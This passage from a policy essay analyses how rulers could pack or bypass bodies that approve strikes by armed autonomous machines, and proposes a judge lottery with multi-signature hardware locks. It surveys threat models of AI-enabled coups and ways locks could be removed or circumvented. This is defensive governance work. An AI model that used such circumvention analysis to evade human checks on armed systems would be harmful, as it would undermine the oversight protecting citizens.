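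The Dutch government has changed the committee's powers without changing its members. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks from before an operation to during or after it, and let ministers appeal against some refusals. The defence minister appealed once in 2025 and won, because the committee had relied on facts that turned out to be wrong. Appeals can correct such mistakes, but the committee says they take up much of a small staff's time. In another case, the committee expected to refuse an extension of a years-long operation under the temporary law. To avoid interrupting the operation during an appeal, it suggested that the agency apply under the ordinary law, and then approved the request. A stricter reviewer might have left the agency to find that route itself.

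In Britain, a minister signs a surveillance warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Opposition parties have no role in choosing the commissioners. The prime minister appoints them from serving or former senior judges, but only on the joint recommendation of the justice minister and the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Body | Who appoints? | Vote needed to appoint | Term | Binding power |
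|---|---|---|---|---|
| G10 Commission | Parliamentary oversight panel | Ordinary majority of the panel, whose own members need a majority of the whole Bundestag | One parliamentary term | Can stop surveillance |
| Bundestag, on deployments | Voters | None | Normally four years | Can refuse or end a mission |
| Dutch committee | Government, from the lower house's nominees | Ordinary majority | Six years, renewable once | Can stop surveillance, subject to some appeals |
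| UK judicial commissioners | Prime minister, on a joint recommendation | None | Three years, renewable | Can refuse a warrant, but the chief commissioner can reverse another commissioner's refusal |

None of these bodies has reserved seats or requires a supermajority for appointments. Their independence depends on custom, professional qualifications and the people who draw up the lists. Britain's short renewable terms are a weakness, because a commissioner who wants another term has a reason to avoid displeasing the people who decide on reappointment. But a prime minister who dislikes a refusal generally cannot dismiss a commissioner without a vote in both houses of Parliament.

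### Hungary's two-thirds rule

Hungary's Constitutional Court shows what can happen to a body that a legislature fills by a two-thirds vote, though the court doesn't approve force or surveillance. Until 2010, appointments required agreement between large, fairly evenly matched blocs on the left and right, according to the magazine The European Conservative. A committee with one member from each party proposed the candidates.

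In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament. It changed the committee that nominates Constitutional Court judges to reflect the parties' shares of seats, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and extended their terms from nine years to 12. By 2013, most of the judges were ones Fidesz had chosen without needing the opposition. The two-thirds rule then protected them, because a later government without a two-thirds majority could not have replaced the system.

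Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015 and needed opposition votes to fill four seats the next year. LMP, a small green party, supplied them. The two-thirds rule had forced Fidesz to negotiate, but only with the opposition party most willing to make a deal.

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán, winning 141 of 199 seats with 53% of the vote, according to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. If seats had matched votes, Tisza would have had about 105 and needed 28 opponents to reach two thirds. It needed none, like Fidesz in 2010. Whether a legislative supermajority rule makes the winning party seek opposition votes therefore depends on the electoral system as well as the threshold.

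Tisza amended Hungary's constitution on July 13. An age limit of 70 ended the terms of four Constitutional Court judges, including the court's president, and new terms returned to nine years (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*). Parliament elected one judge in July by 138 votes to six and five more in September by 137 to six. Fidesz boycotted both votes. The far-right party Mi Hazánk took part and proposed five candidates, but a parliamentary committee rejected them all, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026). Within two months, Tisza had chosen six of the 15 judges without opposition support.

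Tisza argues that it had to undo what Fidesz had done because officials with long terms could have obstructed an elected government for years. The amendment also limits Tisza's own power by letting the judges choose their president again and restoring their power to review budget and tax laws. The new judges include law professors and senior judges, and one told a hearing that striking down a law would be a sign of constitutional success. But Human Rights Watch's *Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) criticised a consultation that lasted only five days. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reported that other critics compared the hurried July appointment with Orbán's methods. If the next government also wins a two-thirds majority, it can cite Tisza's example to justify replacing judges before their terms end.

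Fidesz's long control of appointments did not protect its allies. In August the court, still made up almost entirely of judges from the Fidesz years, refused to strike down the amendments. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) explains that the court's majority followed a rule Fidesz had put in the constitution, which lets judges review only how parliament adopts an amendment, not its content. Several judges criticised the changes but accepted that they could not block them. Attila Horváth, one of the four judges elected with LMP's votes in 2016, dissented and argued for limits on the new majority. His dissent may have been sincere, but it suggests that a candidate acceptable to one opposition party won't necessarily be acceptable to the next.

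Tisza has promised wider consultation on a new constitution. A government bill would create a 40-member body with seats for opposition parties, civil groups and universities. The body would have no power to decide, and the government would write the final text (Gábor 2026, *Így készül az új alkotmány*), so the opposition members could only advise.

### The American privacy board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress, but it can't stop a programme. It has five members with staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Before choosing someone from outside their own party, presidents must consult the other party's leaders in Congress, but they don't have to take the advice.

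In 2023 the board's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to recommend requiring court approval for FBI searches for Americans' messages in Section 702 data. All three Democrats left in January 2025. The Trump administration fired Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that it also fired the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, while The Record describes her departure as already planned.

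Their removal didn't violate the cap, because a cap sets no minimum for the other party. One Republican remained, but a quorum required three members. Staff could continue existing projects, but the board could not open or close any. The surveillance programmes didn't need the board's permission, so they could continue.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the president could dismiss them only for cause. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was still undecided on November 13, 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*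 (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the dismissed members.

Felten has already lost the seat because of the delay. Walton's order allowed Felten to stay until January 2026 at the latest, and LeBlanc until January 2028. If they win now, LeBlanc could return, but that would not restore the quorum without new appointments.

After *Slaughter*, their best argument may be that the board only advises and so doesn't exercise the president's power. If the court accepts that argument, Congress could protect the opposition's members from being fired from bodies a president can ignore, but probably not from a panel that could stop a strike.

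A president can also weaken a party cap by appointing members of only one party. At most five of the US Postal Service's governors may share a party, and by late July 2026 the administration had submitted only Republican nominees (Heckman and Wagner, 2026, *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards*). On a five-member strike panel with a party cap and a quorum both set at three, a president could legally appoint three allies and leave the other two seats empty.

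### Choosing a friendly opponent

Opposition members may have little effect even when all their seats are filled. Suppose the president's three members of the strike panel always approve, and two opposition members each have an independent 20% chance, a figure invented for illustration, of refusing an abusive order. If all five must consent, the opposition members block the order 36% of the time. If a majority decides, their two votes can never block it, though they might persuade a colleague, as a lone judge from the other party seems to do on some appeals panels.

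Suppose the president selects the opposition members and finds two who would refuse only 5% of the time. Even if approval must be unanimous, the chance of a block falls to about 10%. The panel would look just as balanced, because party membership is a poor guide to how someone will vote on a strike.

American experience is more encouraging. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel's *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018) compared appointees at agencies that limit how many members can come from one party. It found that in recent decades presidents had generally appointed real opponents to the other party's seats, partly because polarised parties have fewer members who agree with the other side. Senate leaders had also often recommended the nominees. But the study predates the 2026 ruling that lets a president dismiss such members at will.

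In a less competitive political system, even letting the opposition choose members may not keep an approval body mixed. A week before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the lower house of Russia's parliament asked Vladimir Putin to recognise two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent states. The Communist Party, officially in opposition, had drafted the request.

Members who strongly oppose the president may also block lawful orders. If the opposition sent two members who would each refuse 60% of abusive orders, a unanimity rule would let them block 84% of those orders. But if hostility to the president also led each to refuse 10% of lawful orders, they would block 19% of those. The opposition might also hope that a failed mission would help it win the next election.

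### Who gains when a seat stays empty?

A supermajority rule gives the opposition a say in appointments, but it also lets the opposition block them. Spain's judicial council, which appoints senior judges, needs a three-fifths vote of parliament to renew its membership. Its term ended in December 2018, when the conservative People's Party was in opposition. The old council had a conservative majority and stayed in office, so the party lost little by refusing a deal. In 2021 the governing parties barred the expired council from making senior appointments. This removed the benefit of delay, but vacancies then accumulated on the Supreme Court. The two main parties ended the deadlock in June 2024 by agreeing to name ten members each, which let each side put its own partisans on the council.

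A minority can also demand something unrelated in exchange for its votes. In the German state of Thuringia, the AfD has 32 of 88 seats, so the other parties can't reach two thirds without it. In 2025 it withheld support for committees that help choose judges and prosecutors while demanding a deputy speaker's post. A bill in the same parliament would let an ordinary majority of all members elect the state's surveillance commission (Thüringer Landtag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Thüringer Gesetzes zur Ausführung des Artikel 10-Gesetzes*). That would avoid the AfD's veto but also let the majority choose every member.

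The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, supports supermajority votes for important legal posts but recommends a way out of deadlock. The simplest is to lower the threshold in later rounds, but the commission has warned that this gives the majority little reason to compromise at the start. In the 600-seat chamber, a coalition of 330 could reject every compromise for a month if it knew that 301 votes would then be enough. Alternatives include proportional election, which gives each side some of the seats, and letting a neutral body choose. Germany took a related approach for its constitutional court in December 2024, allowing one house of parliament to elect a new judge if the other can't agree on one.

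Until someone breaks the deadlock, the default rule decides who benefits:

| While the seat is empty | Who gains from delay? |
|---|---|
| Strikes may go ahead without that member | The ruler who wants them |
| All strikes stop | Opponents of the strikes |
| The old member stays | Whichever side prefers the old member |
| A deputy appointed in advance steps in | Neither side, if the deputy is much like the member |

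In Hungary, Tisza feared that Fidesz appointees on a budget council could bring down its government by withholding consent to the budget. The president could have dissolved parliament if it had no budget by the end of March. The July amendment abolished the council's veto.

In Germany, the Bundestag normally has to vote before a major deployment. For a minor one, the government can send the Bundestag a request, and consent is automatic after seven days unless a party group or 5% of the members ask for a debate. A small minority can therefore prevent automatic consent even if the majority stays quiet.

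If an approval body has deputies, there is less to gain from delaying a member's replacement. The Dutch committee has three, who step in when regular members are unavailable. For a strike panel, the opposition could name its member and a deputy together, so removing one would not leave the seat empty. The president would then have to dismiss or discredit both, and the opposition would still need a way to replace them if that happened.

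## Do fixed terms, rotation and random selection slow packing?

Even a ruler who controls every nomination can only fill empty seats. Fixed terms limit how often a seat becomes vacant. If the terms are also staggered, so that they end at different times, a new ruler inherits most of the members.

### How long it takes to fill a majority

The US Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A president who started with no allies on the board and waited for terms to end would need about eight years to fill four seats. The surveillance court has eleven seats with seven-year terms. If those terms were evenly staggered, a new Chief Justice could choose six members in under four years.

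If a body has n seats with T-year terms, a seat opens every T/n years. A majority is (n + 1)/2 seats, so filling a majority takes about T(n + 1)/2n years, or slightly more than half a term. The number of seats makes little difference: with 14-year terms, a ruler needs eight years to fill a majority of seven seats and about seven years to fill a majority of 101.

If every member must consent, appointing a majority isn't enough to guarantee the ruler approval. Suppose each of the seven inherited members has an independent 20% chance of refusing an abusive order (the same invented figure as before), and the ruler's own appointees never refuse. The board would block the order 79% of the time at first, 49% after eight years and still 20% after twelve, when one inherited member remained. Under majority rule, the chance of blocking it would be zero from the eighth year.

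### Members who leave early

Few Federal Reserve governors serve 14 years. Leubsdorf (2025), in *Federal Reserve Board*, calculates that governors since 1936 have stayed an average of 6.9 years, with a median of 5.3. Many finish someone else's term or resign. If each governor stays about seven years, one of the seven seats opens every year, and a president can fill four seats in four years instead of the eight it would take if governors served full terms. Joe Biden took office in January 2021, and by September 2023 his appointees held four seats.

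*Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) measured how long presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to gain control of twelve regulatory commissions. After the White House changed parties, the new president's party took an average of 13 to 14 months to gain a majority, and presidents took an average of 26 months to appoint a majority of the members themselves. Devins and Lewis had expected turnover to make control easy to gain, but found that gaining it was taking longer as senators fought harder over nominees. Outgoing presidents also tend to give their allies the seats with the most time left. The first terms to expire therefore often belong to members of the new president's own party, and refilling them adds no seats for that party.

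Members can slow a takeover by staying. Devins and Lewis found that after the presidency changed parties, commissioners from the opposing party left about four and a half months before their terms ended, compared with eleven months for those from the president's party. Jerome Powell's term as Federal Reserve chair ended in May 2026, but his seat on the board runs until January 2028. According to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?*, Powell said he would stay at least until an investigation into his handling of a building project was over. Trump had appointed three of the other six governors, so Powell's departure would have given him a fourth seat to fill. Firing Lisa Cook would have done the same, but the Supreme Court blocked it.

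For most other agencies, *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss members at any time. A fixed term then sets a date by which a member must leave or be reappointed, but does not protect the member from being dismissed sooner. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 23 full-time federal boards with some rule on party balance, and finds that nearly 40% of such boards have no Democratic members.

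### Adding seats

A ruler who controls the legislature doesn't have to wait for vacancies. If a seven-member board had none of the ruler's allies on it, the ruler could add eight seats, fill them with loyalists and have a majority, eight of 15, the same day.

Venezuela's 1999 constitution gave Supreme Court justices a single 12-year term and required a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly to impeach one. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Courts*, lawyers believed by early 2004 that the 20 justices were evenly split between allies and opponents of President Hugo Chávez. The court had angered his supporters by finding too little evidence to prosecute four generals accused of joining a 2002 coup. Its electoral chamber had also ruled that a referendum on removing Chávez should go ahead.

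In May 2004 Chávez signed a law adding 12 seats, two in each of the court's six chambers, which was enough to turn a 10–10 split into 22–10. A nominee who failed to win two thirds in three votes needed only a simple majority in the fourth. The law also let a simple majority "nullify" a justice's appointment on vague grounds, such as harming the court's prestige. The justice who had written the coup ruling lost his seat within weeks, and two who had supported the referendum resigned. In December the governing coalition filled 17 seats at once. According to Human Rights Watch (2004), it did not tell opposition legislators the nominees' names until the vote.

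Chávez's supporters said that opposition judges had been ignoring the law, and some argued that the court needed more people to handle its cases. Four serving justices and one former justice told Human Rights Watch that only two of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. Four Venezuelan lawyers later examined 45,474 decisions by three chambers over about nine years and found none against the government, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014). The count covers only the years after the takeover began, but it is hard to believe that the government had the better case every time.

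Kosař and Šipulová conclude in *Comparative Court-Packing* (2022) that adding seats is the most common way to pack a high court, perhaps because it appears to respect the law. Argentina expanded its high court from five justices to nine in 1990, and Turkey expanded its constitutional court from 11 to 17. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding a US Supreme Court justice for each one over 70 who had served ten years and declined to retire, which would have given him six seats to fill immediately. The plan failed, but justices serve for life, so vacancies come irregularly, and Roosevelt had filled seven of the nine seats by the end of 1941.

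It is harder to judge whether Utah packed its Supreme Court when it went from five justices to seven in January 2026, a change reported by The Daily Universe. The judges had not asked for the change, and legislators were preparing to appeal a ruling that could cost Republicans a seat in Congress, Newsday reported. However, most states have five or seven justices, and two new justices can't outvote the other five.

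Courts sometimes need more judges. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from 13 to 33 judges between 2003 and 2020. Kosař and Šipulová do not count this as packing because several presidents filled the seats gradually. A rule that new seats open one at a time, or only after the next election, would allow such growth but make it much less useful for packing.

Adding members would not work on a panel that requires unanimous consent, because the old members would keep their vetoes. The ruler would have to change the voting rule as well, which would make the purpose more obvious.

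### One term or several

Britain's judicial commissioners can seek another term, and evidence from the European Court of Human Rights suggests that the prospect of reappointment can affect judges' decisions. Until 2010, that court's judges served six-year terms and could seek another, normally only if their government nominated them again. The court then switched to single nine-year terms, including for judges already serving, who became less inclined to favour the states that had nominated them. Molbæk-Steensig found in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that judges with single terms also wrote more opinions criticising those states and fewer defending them.

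*Shaping the Bench*, a study of reappointments to the European Union's top court, challenges the view that renewable terms weaken independence. It found that governments reappointed most judges because they cared about a judge's influence as well as ideology. But they still dropped some judges over ideology, even though the court votes in secret. A government may also want an influential judge who can shape the law, but a ruler has little reason to keep an approver who is good at blocking strikes.

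Single terms don't remove every reward. A colonel who approves strikes for four years and then returns to an ordinary career still depends on superiors for the next promotion. Someone close to retirement has less to gain, although a ruler could still offer a job or an honour afterwards.

### Rotating the approvers

Rotation moves people between posts on a schedule, usually to prevent corruption. Germany's federal government issued a directive in 1998 to rotate officials in sensitive posts. The economist Klaus Abbink tested rotation in an experiment at the University of Bonn in March 1999 and published the final version of his paper in 2004.

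*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds as a firm and a public official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, the firm could pay a fee of two tokens to offer the official up to nine. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave both players 36 tokens each, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants three.

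The official therefore lost six tokens by doing the favour. The experimenters tripled any bribe the official accepted, so after a bribe of six and a corrupt choice, both players had 48. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings. A selfish official in a single round would take the bribe and still choose honestly, so a sensible firm would offer nothing.

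Abbink matched firms and officials at random every round, whereas an earlier experiment with the same game had kept each firm with the same official throughout. With random matching, the average bribe was 44% lower (1.65 tokens instead of 2.93), and officials made the corrupt choice in 14% of rounds instead of 43%. They rejected bribes about as often but were less likely to make the corrupt choice after accepting one.

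Rotation also reduced corrupt decisions in later experiments, but results differed on whether it discourages people from offering bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour when bribed. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes.

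These results would apply to a targeting officer who brings requests to the same colonel every night and builds up favours. They apply less well to a ruler, who stays in place while the colonels rotate and can still reward one of them with a promotion two postings later.

Rotation can even help a ruler. Imperial China barred officials from governing their home provinces and usually moved them after a few years. These rules made it harder for officials to favour relatives, but also meant a magistrate ordered to crush a revolt had fewer friends among the rebels. Many of the troops sent to Beijing in 1989 likewise came from distant regions. Zeng's *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* treats rotation in modern China as a routine way for the central government to control officials.

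An approver from the city where the drones are flying might be the most likely to refuse, so it matters who sets the schedule. Unless the law fixes the length of each posting, commanders can transfer an approver as punishment for refusing and describe the transfer as routine rotation.

### Drawing five names from a hundred

A lottery prevents the ruler from choosing who decides a particular request. Athenian courts used one in the fourth century BC, drawing jurors on the morning of the trial so that nobody knew whom to bribe.

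Suppose a computer draws five approvers at random from a pool of 100 for each strike request. Some of the pool are loyalists who always say yes, and everyone else refuses any abusive order. If all five must consent, an abusive strike goes ahead only when the draw produces five loyalists. If a majority decides, three are enough. The last column shows what happens under unanimity if the ruler's staff can take a refused request to new panels until 50 have seen it:

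| Loyalists in the pool | All five must consent | Majority decides | All must consent, up to 50 panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 | 0.9% | 31% | 35% |
| 60 | 7% | 69% | 98% |
| 80 | 32% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The lottery slows packing because the ruler has to influence the whole pool. On a standing panel, five loyalists guarantee approval. With the lottery and a unanimity rule, even 80 loyalists in the pool would get an abusive strike approved only about a third of the time. But a random draw from a packed pool mostly produces packed panels, so the rules for entering the pool matter as much as the draw.

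The 0.9% figure optimistically assumes that everyone who isn't a loyalist refuses. If the 60 non-loyalists each refuse only 20% of the time, a panel drawn from a pool with 40 loyalists approves an abusive strike about 53% of the time. If the staff can try five panels, they get approval about 98% of the time. A lottery prevents the ruler from handpicking a panel, but it doesn't make any individual member more willing to refuse.

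### When people can choose their judge

American patent lawsuits offer evidence of how much people value choosing their judge. In 2021 nearly a quarter of all new US patent lawsuits went to one judge, Alan Albright, because every patent case filed in Waco, Texas, went to him and patent owners liked how he ran his court. In July 2022 the chief judge of the district ordered that each new patent case filed there be randomly assigned to one of 12 judges. Filings in Waco then fell sharply.

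The choice can also affect national policy. In November 2022, opponents of the abortion pill mifepristone sued in Amarillo, Texas, where nearly every civil case went to Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee who had worked for a conservative Christian legal group. In April 2023 he suspended the drug's approval. Higher courts kept it available, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the opponents had no right to sue. The federal courts' policymaking body recommended in March 2024 that districts assign such cases at random among all their judges, but Amarillo's district declined to do so.

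Even where a court assigns cases at random, people may try again for a different judge if they dislike the one they get. In April 2022, lawyers challenging an Alabama law on medical treatment for transgender minors dropped two lawsuits after both went to the same judge. Some of them soon filed another with different plaintiffs, and it went to that judge too. Three federal judges later found that 11 lawyers had tried to manipulate the assignment.

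A strike panel would need a similar bar on resubmitting rejected requests, but it could not be absolute because circumstances change. The truck driver might refuse to stop at a checkpoint an hour after the panel rejects the strike. Sending the new evidence to the same five people would allow for that, and would also prevent staff from changing one detail and calling it a new request.

Barring resubmission would not stop staff from waiting for a friendlier panel. If the computer drew one panel each morning for all of that day's requests, staff could see who was on duty and hold an abusive request until a more lenient panel was on duty. To prevent this, the computer would have to draw the panel after staff filed the request.

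Whoever runs the draw can also manipulate it. In 1963 a judge on the federal appeals court for much of the American South accused its chief judge of assigning desegregation cases to panels dominated by four colleagues who supported civil rights. A chief judge who opposed desegregation could have used the same method. Software doesn't remove the problem. Poland's justice ministry began assigning cases by computer in 2018 and at first refused to disclose how the program worked. To detect manipulation, an outsider would need to inspect the program and keep a record of every draw.

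### Experience and secrecy

Abbink's experiment did not measure the drawbacks of rotation, but he noted that officials need time to learn each new job, and that people who must be able to do several jobs need more training and perhaps higher pay. During the Vietnam War, US Army officers often commanded a battalion for only about six months, and critics complained that commanders left just as they had learned the job.

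An inexperienced approver may miss an ambulance in the footage or refuse a lawful strike because the screen is confusing. In the earlier example, five officers who each wrongly refused 2% of lawful orders blocked about 10% of them under a unanimity rule. If inexperience doubled each officer's error rate to 4%, they would block about 18%. Choosing panels by lottery also limits experience, even if nobody changes jobs. If a pool of 100 handled 200 requests a year in panels of five, each member would decide only about ten a year. Training exercises with old cases could provide some of the practice they miss.

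New panels may also miss patterns. Five people who review one boat strike might accept thin evidence as adequate. A standing panel that had seen 20 such strikes might notice that the evidence was always thin in the same way. Giving each new panel a summary of earlier decisions would help, but it would also show more secrets to more people.

Secrecy is probably the strongest objection to a large pool. Suppose each member had a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five members and 63% with 100. Each leak could do less damage, because a member of the large pool would know about ten strikes instead of all 200. A foreign spy service would have more people to recruit, but could not know which of them would decide a particular request. Officials could also use security clearances to exclude people likely to refuse requests.

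## Which combination of rules would be hardest to pack, and what would it cost?

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They suggest two ways to arrange this. Small groups of weapons could each answer to a different junior officer, so that a general could direct a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large force could act together, but only on orders that several senior officials approve. Bigger changes to its aims could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

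Dividing the drones among officers and requiring joint approval protect against different dangers. Suppose 1,000 armed drones answer to 50 officers with 20 drones each. A general who wants all 1,000 for a coup needs all 50 officers to agree. But a president who wants to fire on one crowd may need only 20 drones, and so only one willing officer. Joint approval works better against that order, because the president can't choose whom to ask. Dividing the drones prevents a coup only if each share is small. Davidson told the podcast host Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a plotter with 10% of the machines could succeed if the other 90% did nothing.

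The proposal leaves open who would appoint the senior officials and who could dismiss them. If the president does both, adding signatures achieves little, as with the five officers who shared an appointer.

Later proposals specify what the humans must do in more detail than who they must be. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from July, would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of autonomous weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it has support from both parties. The defence secretary would write procedures for identifying each responsible commander or operator. The secretary would also have to tell Congress how far the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would help measure their drawbacks.

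A Senate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand would require a high-ranking Pentagon official to approve "high-consequence actions", according to Gizmodo. That could leave the decision with one person the president can dismiss. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which designs veto bodies for research, warns against giving a veto to one individual, who may use it out of bias or political motives. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds that they don't settle how much time, information and independence operators need.

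### A design for armed machines at home

The case for outside approvers is strongest when a government wants to use armed autonomous systems inside its own country. The people at risk are its own citizens, and it usually has police and soldiers who could do the job instead.

The simplest rule would be a ban, which has no members to pack. The Forethought paper tentatively suggests that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Recent history gives some support for relying on people. Various commanders refused orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, according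 to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

But a total ban might not last. If an armed group seized a power station, a government might ask Congress to repeal the ban, and a frightened Congress might agree. Congress could instead keep the ban and let a panel grant exceptions. An American version might look like this:

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size | A pool of 60 federal judges. Five hear each request, and all five must consent |
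| Appointers | None. A lottery in each of the 12 regional circuits picks five judges who have served at least eight years |
| Terms | Five years, once only. One seat in each circuit changes every year |
| Draw | After the government files a request, a computer puts the pool in random order. The first five judges it can reach decide |
| Removal | Only for misconduct or incapacity, after a hearing before other judges |
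| Empty seats | The lottery fills them at once. If fewer than five judges are available, the machines stay locked |
| Emergencies | The panel answers within two hours, and silence counts as a refusal. Police and soldiers act in the meantime |
| What an approval covers | One place and one purpose, for up to 24 hours. An officer still approves each shot |

The pool consists of judges because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss almost anyone else. The eight-year rule excludes nearly every judge the current president appointed, since a president who serves two consecutive terms leaves after eight years. It works less well for Donald Trump, because his terms were four years apart and his first appointees began to qualify in 2025.

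Someone could still rig the computer. To prevent that, the courts' administrators and Congress's audit office could each seal a number from 0 to 59, then open both together. They would add the numbers, subtract 60 if the total was 60 or more, and pick the judge with the resulting number on a list. As long as one office chose its number at random and kept it secret, every judge would be equally likely to be picked, whatever the other office did.

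James Robertson's objection to a drone court, that judges should not give advance permission to kill, applies here too. But judges already approve domestic searches and wiretaps, and a president's claim to unreviewable power is weaker at home than on a foreign battlefield. Congress might improve the law's chances of surviving a court challenge by making it a condition of funding the machines.

### Which attacks would it survive?

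| Method | What the design does about it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing loyalists | Nobody chooses the members | Yes, unless the ruler's side already fills the courts |
| Adding seats | New members come from the same lottery | Yes, unless a new law also changes the lottery |
| Dismissing those who refuse | Judges hold their posts for life | Yes |
| Rejecting members through security clearances | Judges don't need clearances | Yes |
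| Leaving seats empty | The lottery fills them | Yes |
| Asking again after a refusal | New evidence goes back to the same five judges | Yes |
| Waiting for a friendly panel | The draw comes after the request | Yes |
| Using another force | Every agency's armed machines carry the same lock | Only if the law covers all of them |
| Renaming the weapon | The law covers any uncrewed machine that carries a weapon | Partly |
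| Misleading the panel | A lawyer argues against each request and sees the same file | Partly |
| Threatening the judges | The panel's names stay secret until it has decided | Partly |
| Repealing the law or removing the lock | Both take time and other people's help | No |

The design is harder to pack than to bypass. If it covered only the military, a president could bypass it by giving the mission to an immigration agency, a contractor or a friendly governor's National Guard. To prevent that, the law would have to cover every armed machine that any of them operates in the country.

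Narrow definitions are another way to avoid the panel. Gillibrand's bill would not restrict semi-autonomous systems, non-lethal ones or those used for "so-called defensive purposes", according to Responsible Statecraft, which quotes advocates who fear that such gaps could make new laws ineffective. The bill might not cover a drone that fires rubber bullets at a crowd, for more than one reason. The design avoids this problem by covering any machine that is uncrewed and armed. This includes drones that a person flies remotely, so police forces that own them would probably object.

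The panel would also mostly see what officials gave it. An opposing lawyer might notice that the footage stops just before the shooting starts, but could not produce footage that officials had hidden.

A lottery can't make judges braver, and this one would achieve almost nothing in a country like Venezuela, where the ruler has already replaced the judges.

### Locks that need several keys

A panel's refusal has no effect if the drones fly anyway. Engineers could reduce that risk by building the approval into the weapon, as they did with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent American nuclear weapons from arming. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where officials feared that allied troops or a rogue officer might use a weapon without authorization. Later versions lock out anyone who enters several wrong codes.

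These locks guard against unauthorised use, but they don't restrain a president who orders a launch, because the codes come down the chain of command. They also depend on the people who set the codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that commanders kept the missiles' code at eight zeros until 1977 so that it would not slow a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code.

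A lock can restrain a ruler only if opening it requires keys that the ruler doesn't control. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a code among several people. Suppose the code is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each official knows a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two officials can draw the line and read off the code, but one official alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If the line is replaced with a curve that takes five points to determine, five officials are needed to open the lock.

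*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for military AI. Each designated officer has a separate system that checks an order and contributes part of a credential if the order passes. The weapon can use force only when enough parts are combined, so one hacked component can't authorise force. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later work. The scheme is better suited to stopping hackers and rogue commanders than to stopping a president who can replace the officers.

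In the judges' version, each of the 60 would hold a personal digital key. The five on a panel would sign an order naming the place, purpose and expiry time, and a chip in the firing circuit would check all five signatures. Changing even the street name in the order would invalidate the signatures. When the order expired, the weapon would lock again, even without a radio link.

The lock would bind a ruler only as long as nobody could alter or remove it on the ruler's orders. If the check were ordinary software, a single update could remove it from every drone. A chip is harder to remove because someone has to open each machine. If each drone took a technician half a day, 100 technicians would need 50 working days to remove the locks from 10,000 drones, and any of them might tell a journalist. But a ruler who needed only 20 drones to use against one crowd could have them ready in half a day.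 If robots could do the work, the ruler would also avoid the risk of a technician leaking it.

A second lock from a different maker would help somewhat. Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's could shut it down, so that a ruler would have to win over both suppliers. Who ran the system would also matter. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that centralised government AI systems leave fewer institutions able to veto their use. By the same reasoning, if one office maintained the locks for every agency, the ruler would need to control only that office.

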